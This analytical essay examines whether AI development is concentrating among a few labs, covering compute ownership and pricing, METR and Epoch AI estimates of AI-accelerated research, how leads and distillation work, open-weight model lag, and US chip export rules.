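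The owners of compute have already begun to take part of the labs' profits. SpaceX built data centers before it had customers for them, then rented capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, according to Dylan Patel. Chip suppliers can raise their prices too. A supplier in a market with a high HHI could probably charge more, but it won't necessarily do so. TSMC has raised its prices slowly, while the makers of high-bandwidth memory have raised theirs quickly, even though their market is much less concentrated.

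He expects most compute to keep renting for less than $20 million per megawatt through 2027, because a typical cloud company has to sign up a customer before it can borrow the money to build. Only a few companies can afford to build first and wait for a better offer, and he named SpaceX and Meta.

The companies that own most of the world's AI compute may decide to keep it rather than sell it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips of its own design. Google needs compute for search, advertising and Gemini, and Meta needs it to choose what people see on Instagram. Either could refuse to sell even at a high price if it thought its own models might catch up.

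Limits on releasing models would reduce what the labs can afford to bid. In August, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and Anthropic was holding back what people took to be the next version of Mythos, its most capable model. A lab that can't sell its best model has to sell an older one, which rivals may have matched, so it earns less per megawatt. This restraint has since weakened. By October, Astra was on sale and was among the models that businesses in Ramp's data spent the most on.

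Financing may be the hardest limit to avoid. Dylan Patel's firm projects $11 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029 and expects companies to borrow about $5 trillion of it. Large technology companies used to pay for new data centers from their profits, but Patel said those profits no longer cover the cost. Meta has recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, and his rough guess is that it would be willing to pay 8%. Borrowing at that rate would raise borrowing costs for everyone else, and he expects political resistance to grow as those costs rise.

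The labs are also taking on a great deal of risk. EconoTimes reports that some of Anthropic's compute contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If lenders doubted that demand would keep up, they might stop financing data centers whose main customer was a lab that had already promised hundreds of billions of dollars to other suppliers.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's figures are the best available check on where the two labs started. They express compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, so newer chips count for more. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, with ranges that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

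| Lab | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s, or about 18% of the around 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All five labs together had about 38%. Much of the rest went to things like recommending videos, running open-weight models and serving smaller AI companies.

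These estimates match the direction of change that Dylan Patel predicts. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. As a simple illustration, Epoch AI assumed that the two labs had 20% of the world's computing power in May 2026 and would keep quadrupling theirs each year while the world's tripled. On those assumptions, the labs would pass half in the middle of 2029, about six months later than Patel predicts.

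A lab with a small share of the compute supply can grow by taking compute from other users, but once it has most of the supply, it can grow only as fast as the supply does. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

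OpenAI's own plans also look more modest than the forecast. Epoch AI reported in May that OpenAI's internal projection for 2027 was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, perhaps 12, while Dylan Patel's figures imply nearly 18 for each lab. OpenAI may have raised its target since then, but if both labs ended 2027 with 12, together they would have about a quarter of the world's compute, measured in gigawatts, instead of more than a third. They would then need nearly 90% of the compute added in 2028 to reach half.

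A lab also doesn't necessarily control the compute it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs. Dylan Patel counts Amazon's computers as Anthropic's when they are running Claude for Amazon's customers, but Anthropic may not be able to move them to research. Epoch AI estimates that how such cases are counted changes the labs' totals by 10% to 25%. A long contract gives a lab a strong claim on a data center, but the owner still has the building and the chips if the lab can't pay or a government orders the owner to cut the lab off.

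### Two buyers

Even if the forecast is right, there would be two dominant buyers of compute, each with perhaps a quarter of the world's supply. They would bid against each other, which would help the companies that own the data centers. Each could also offer customers an alternative to the other.

However, the argument includes no reason why the process would stop at two labs. If one lab earned $80 million per megawatt and the other $50 million, the first could outbid the second for computing power, just as both now outbid smaller companies. Dylan Patel himself said that "every force is screeching towards centralization" and found it frightening.

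The owners of compute have a reason to prevent this, because a data center company with only one possible customer has to accept whatever that customer offers. Amazon and Google each rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, and would probably want to keep both labs in business. They might still let one fall behind if the other could pay much more, and how much a lab can pay depends mainly on how far ahead its models are.

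## Whether automated AI research lets the leader pull away

Korinek and Vipra worried that a lab could use its models to build the next ones faster and move further ahead each time. Whether this happens depends on how much the models speed up research and on whether rivals can get the same help.

### How far the loop has gone

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Researchers at a lab think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, test it on small models, and use what works in the next large training run. When a model takes over some of these steps, it helps produce a successor that is better at them, so the next round goes faster. The loop is complete once a model can design and train its successor without human help.

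No lab has reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain, because more code doesn't always mean more useful work. In March it polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. The company thought that was somewhat too high as well.

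Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a low and a high benchmark. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

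Claude's judgment about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5, the best model the previous November, scored 51%. The increase shows that the models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general, because all the examples were human mistakes.

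### METR's estimate of a doubling

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding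 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might well pay more for a company whose research was speeding up. However, Anthropic had been more cautious than METR in August, when it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

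Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has not sped up either, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster.

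Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is close to her figure. But her result depends heavily on how much overall progress has sped up. If that speedup is only 1.4 times, similar arithmetic gives a labor speedup of about three times, before accounting for ideas running out.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, argues that such an explosion could take different forms depending on how much of the economy it needs. The paper's percentages are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

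| Kind | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, perhaps one company |
| AI-technology | Chip research and design as well | Many months to produce new chips | 75% | Chip suppliers too, mostly in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
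| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories as well | Years to build factories | 90% | Many countries and industries, including China and the Gulf states |

Of the three kinds of explosion, a software explosion is the most dangerous for a multipolar world. Chip suppliers such as TSMC and ASML would have little leverage over a lab that could keep improving its models on the chips it already had, though the companies that own its data centers could still cut it off. In the other two kinds, the lab would have to keep buying new chips or factories from firms in several countries, and those firms and their governments could bargain with it.

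Whether better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that doubling the research effort produces 1.2 doublings in how much a lab gets out of its chips, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, a value of 1.2 means each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes less than a third as long as the first. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow. Progress accelerates only if the value is above 1, a threshold close to the central estimate and well inside the range.

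Even a successful software explosion would eventually reach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues guess that better software could improve efficiency by about twelve orders of magnitude before then, which they equate with about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would probably be more than enough for the first company to get there to overwhelm its rivals.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moderately raised his odds of an explosion. Better models had added more research labor than he expected. Research had also sped up without faster growth in compute, which counts against economists who thought a compute shortage would cancel out extra labor almost immediately. But he still calls an explosion "far from inevitable". He thinks the shortage could slow research later, and that some new methods may only work in larger training runs than a lab can afford.

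### What a lead in time is worth

If ability doubles every *d* months, a lab that is *t* months ahead is ahead in ability by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

The usual measure of ability here is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. The doubling time used to be about seven months.

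| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 512 |

At the current pace, if the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, a lab three months behind can do 15-hour tasks and a lab nine months behind can do tasks of just under five hours. Many customers would accept the 15-hour model at a discount. If ability doubled every month, the lab three months behind could do only tasks of a little over three hours, and the two products would hardly compete for the same work.

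A lead can therefore become much more valuable even if it stays the same length. A rival three months behind might be a serious competitor in an ordinary year, but during an intelligence explosion it could be far behind in capability.

### What the length of a task measures

A 27-hour horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model works alone. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the people it times have little background on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who knows the project would often finish sooner.

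The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check most of the answers, but real research is messier. When METR recently had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where labs can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers.

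A lab that is 1.8 times ahead in task length might be further ahead than that in writing code but level with its rivals in choosing research directions. If judgment is what limits research, the coding advantage will speed up the next model less than the formula implies.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This error would affect all the models in much the same way, so it would mostly cancel out when comparing two labs.

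In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth in time horizons at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November, growth had not slowed, but it had not sped up much either, so the public time horizons give little sign that AI progress has become self-reinforcing.

The clearest sign that progress is speeding up comes from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. That explanation doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

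### How far apart the leading labs are

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain keeps its lead throughout, and that lead matters more as research speeds up.

In early 2026, the actual gap was at or below the bottom of that range. METR measured a time horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, slightly ahead of the 5 or so hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. About two months later, in February, Anthropic moved ahead when its Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, reached about 6.5. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 1.8 times as long, which is a lead of a little over three months at the current doubling time.

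Even this gap could be partly noise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes OpenAI's score. METR had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

The gap in late 2026 is harder to estimate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models both sold well to businesses in October, which would be surprising if one lab were nine months behind on the work those customers pay for. But sales don't reflect the quality of unreleased models, which matter most to research speed. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so there is no equally detailed estimate for its competitors. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers does not show that other labs are speeding up less. METR suggests the figure may be lower because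 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI 2027* may have underestimated the speed of progress. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's measured acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But so far no single lab has held the stable lead the scenario assumed.

### Whether the lead itself grows

Suppose two labs have the same staff and compute, the speed of each lab's research depends only on how good its own models are, and one lab is three months ahead. The follower reaches each level of ability three months after the leader did, then improves from there at the same speed the leader did. It therefore stays three months behind, even during an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement can turn the same three-month lead into a larger gap in ability, but the lead gets longer only if something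 else lengthens it.

More compute could let the leader pull away. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiment compute matter equally, that would make OpenAI's research about 21% faster than Anthropic's, all else equal. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead and progresses 20% faster than its rival. In a year it makes the progress that would take the rival 14.4 months, so its lead grows to 5.4 months. At today's doubling time, the leader would go from 1.8 times the rival's ability to 2.8 times.

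That is a real advantage, but it takes a year to build up, and the lab with the most compute does not always have the best model. Anthropic took the lead in February with less compute than OpenAI. The leader would pull away much faster if its better models also brought in enough revenue to outbid its rivals for chips.

Better internal models help the leader less when experiments are the bottleneck. A thousand automated researchers can propose ideas faster than a lab can test them, and most tests need chips. If labor and compute matter equally, doubling labor alone speeds up the search for better methods by only 41%. If compute matters more than labor, a better model helps even less. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind this conclusion.

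Diminishing returns also help the follower. If each improvement takes longer than the last, a lead of the same number of months gives a smaller advantage. The leader also has to discover which ideas work, while a follower that learns the answer can skip the failures. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and rivals can learn from a published result what is possible even if it omits the method. Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation.

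Anthropic evidently thinks leaks of this kind would matter. It told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages about how Anthropic does research could speed up its competitors, an employee who moves to one of them presumably could too.

### Using the leader's own model against it

The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out that a follower might not need the leader's secrets, because it can use the leader's product. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and could end up ahead without having paid for any of the earlier research.

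The follower would need a large cluster of chips. OpenAI's own researchers may also have an early GPT-9 by the time customers can use GPT-8. Still, the follower would have nearly as good a research assistant as the leader. It would also have easier problems left to solve, because the leader would already have made the simplest improvements. So the gap should shrink unless the leader has much more compute.

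A lab can try to stop customers from using its models to build competing ones. It can ban this in its terms of service, limit how much any customer can use, or cut a customer off, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. But it is hard for a lab to tell whether a customer's programming work is for an online shop or a new AI model, especially if the customer buys access through another company.

A lab can more reliably stop a follower from using its best model by keeping it in-house. How much this helps depends on how long the lab waits to release it. Suppose the follower's own models are three months behind the leader's. If the leader releases each model after one month, the follower can do its research with a model that is one month old. If the leader waits six months, the released model is worse than the follower's own, so the follower gains nothing from Whitfill's strategy. Each lab then relies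 on its own models. With equal resources, the leader stays three months ahead, so withholding models does more to protect its lead than to lengthen it.

Anthropic did this for a while with Mythos Preview. Its researchers were using the model in March 2026, before the company announced it in April. Anthropic then offered it only to selected organizations, mainly to find security flaws in important software, while ordinary customers got Opus 4.7. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. The trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the 4.8-point difference equals about four months of progress at the old pace. That is longer than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on METR's tasks in February.

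Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because a model that could find so many security flaws was dangerous. The flaws were real, and the model found more than ten thousand serious ones in its first weeks. But restricting a model for safety has the same effect on a follower as restricting it for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back models in August. METR's estimate, which covers the period up to October, includes scores from several models that Anthropic had not released.

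So far, release delays seem to have lasted months. Longer ones would be expensive, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. A lab that held back its best model for a year would be selling one its rivals had probably matched, and it would have less money for the compute its research needs. It could afford to wait longer if even its older model was ahead of everyone else's. It could also use the hidden model to make products it can sell without giving anyone access to the model, such as finished software or drug designs.

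## How rivals and open-weight models catch up

A lab that keeps its best model in-house can still lose its lead if rivals read its published research, hire its staff or distill the models it does sell. Chips also become cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. These savings help the leader too, but they matter more to a follower, because they let it match last year's best model on a much smaller budget.

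### Research, staff and cheaper training

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched o1 four months later with R1 and published its method, which automatically rewards a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's secrecy gave it only a short head start, and after DeepSeek's paper every other lab could use the technique.

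Employees who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them. California, home to most of the leading American labs, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on very generous terms. Its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 in April 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scored 157.7. Meta had plenty of chips before it hired these researchers, so compute alone doesn't explain the recovery.

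The same data show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. GPT-4 took an estimated 21 trillion trillion calculations to train and scored 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took 3.3 trillion trillion and scored 133. Even ignoring V3's higher score, that means the requirement halved about every eight months. Anson Ho and colleagues found the same rate in a 2024 study of language models going back to 2012.

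If chips also gave 30% more computing per dollar each year, a training run that cost $4 billion one year would cost about $1.1 billion the next. But a follower that rents its chips may get little of the hardware saving, because the leading labs have been bidding up rental prices.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The developer collects questions that require the skills it wants the student to learn, such as fixing bugs, and stores the teacher's answers. It then discards the bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code to check that it works. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

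For a question *x* and a stored answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, this training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher actually wrote next. A token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to *L*. Once training has raised the chance to 80%, the same token adds only 0.22.

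The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters. If it owns the teacher, it can also copy the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher might have written, as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues did at Google in 2015. These probabilities contain more information than the answer alone, but labs generally don't give outsiders the full set.

Distillation takes little compute because the student model gets worked solutions instead of discovering them itself. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on one mid-sized model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition after training on R1's answers, compared with 47% after learning by trial and error.

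Training a student model on a teacher model's answers works less well for anything the questions don't cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human judges, but gained little on factual knowledge or on tasks missing from the training data. Reasoning has since become easier to copy, because newer teachers can write out their steps. Long jobs are still difficult, because a student trained only on the teacher's successful attempts may be unable to recover from a mistake that the teacher would never have made. Practice can fix some of this but takes compute.

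Distillation also doesn't replace pre-training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models. At 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 46 billion tokens and cost about $920,000 at Opus 5.5 prices. Moonshot pre-trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, over 300 times as many. A follower can buy a lot of skill for a million dollars, but it first has to build a model that can learn it.

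### Measures against distillation

Labs try to stop distillation by looking for accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions and by hiding most of a model's reasoning, which is probably the most useful part to copy. OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract this hidden reasoning.

In July, before Anthropic published its count, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was a copy. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's improvement to original work on the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a lab can design a better model and also train it on another model's answers. The practice seems to be widespread in China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements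 and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

The defenses have started to work. Z.ai, another Chinese lab, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

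Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If OpenAI and Anthropic blocked copying perfectly, but Google's model was two months behind theirs and easy to copy, the block would delay a follower by only about two months. So a single leader can't do much to stop distillation unless it is far ahead of every other lab that sells a good model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

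Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. From January to May 2026, that date was four months earlier on average. In an earlier analysis, it found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly." Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly redraws its data many times and recalculates the scores. It counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these trials. The average lag is six months if the open model must have the higher central score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than the 150.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but lower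 than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November.

Open models may be more than six months behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks. The best open model was 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for cybersecurity from the British government's AI institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more estimates for particular skills.

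| What the test measures | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |
| Cyber ability, August 2026 | Semafor | 4–7 |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Following furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 |

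Open models' lag seems to have shrunk a lot during 2024 and grown a little since. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in late 2024, though with a different method. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag's low point in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has it growing since. Epoch AI's averages also rose slightly, from three months to four.

None of these comparisons includes the leading labs' unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

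### Who makes the models people download

Anyone can publish an open-weight model, and most developers do so on the website Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

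Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of it. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. It was the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen group together had about 14%. Most of the remaining downloads were of models made by unaffiliated users and by international online groups that don't belong to any one country.

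Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one developer has everything. Both measures fell until 2024, then rose in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. The market was still far from concentrated. The shares of the ten most downloaded developers give an HHI of about 460, and all the others could add only about 100.

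That figure counts repackagers as developers. The largest, a group called lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads. It mostly compresses other people's models so they can run on ordinary computers. If downloads were credited to whoever trained the original model, the index would probably be higher.

Download counts are a poor measure of who is close to the frontier. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while GLM-5.5 is planned to have about 3 trillion. A hobbyist who tries a small model once also counts as much as a company that downloads a large one and serves it to a million customers. Longpre and colleagues cite other research in which closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue.

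### Chinese labs and American chips

Chinese labs are the main test of whether a follower can keep up, because they make most of the best open-weight models and have much less compute than their American competitors. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Their list covered only a small part of the world's total and counted machines by location, so China's share left out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

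Nvidia chips rented outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). American export rules restricted shipments of such chips to China but left ways for Chinese labs to use them in other countries' data centers.

The US government moved to close this gap on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

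The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take more than seven months to do the final training run for Kimi K2.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers operating together as a single system count as one. A lab could still rent several separate clusters, but training one model across them is hard.

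Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also extends the license requirement to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. In January, by contrast, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to get a license to sell some chips to China.

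Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If each new Kimi model comes out two months behind the frontier, the lag would grow to eight months before the next release on a six-month schedule and to 14 months on a yearly one. The average lag would be five months on the first schedule and eight on the second. The lag for open models as a whole would grow less if other labs released good ones in between.

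Moonshot is trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Constantin notes that Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data center with Chinese chips, but one source thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like one three or four times as large.

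The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes simultaneous pressure from the American government and American labs. The two measures could do more together than either would alone, because a lab that is short of compute has more reason to copy good answers, and needs even more compute to find its own if it can't. However, the rule is only a few weeks old, and nobody yet knows how many licenses the government will grant.

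### Catching up or following cheaply

DeepSeek-R1 is still the best example of an open model reaching the frontier. It matched the best model people could use when it came out, but OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month earlier, in December 2024, and had not yet released it.

Kimi K3 matched top American models on several benchmarks in July 2026. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argued that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. It said nobody had used R1, an earlier open model, for valuable work. But by August Anthropic was selling better models, and its revenue kept growing.

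Comparing models of equal ability can hide how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT-5.4 that was only 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Both scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Chinese models handled about two thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter in July, but this is even weaker evidence of catching up. It shows that developers will use a cheap model when it is good enough. Overall, the evidence suggests that the trailing labs follow the frontier closely and occasionally jump forward to nearly reach it, but no open-weight model has held the lead.

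### The open-weights letter

The release of Kimi K3 also started a political fight. The White House science office and the Treasury were considering limits on open-weight models for national security reasons, and accused some Chinese teams of distilling American models. Twenty-five American companies and organizations published an open letter on July 24 defending open models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the signers.

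The letter's signers argue that open models let more organizations use advanced AI, free customers from dependence on one supplier and keep a few companies from taking all the benefits. They also argue that a country's strength in AI depends on how widely its industries use the technology, not on who has the best model. They consider a blanket ban on distillation or open models self-defeating, since it would hurt American developers without stopping foreign ones.

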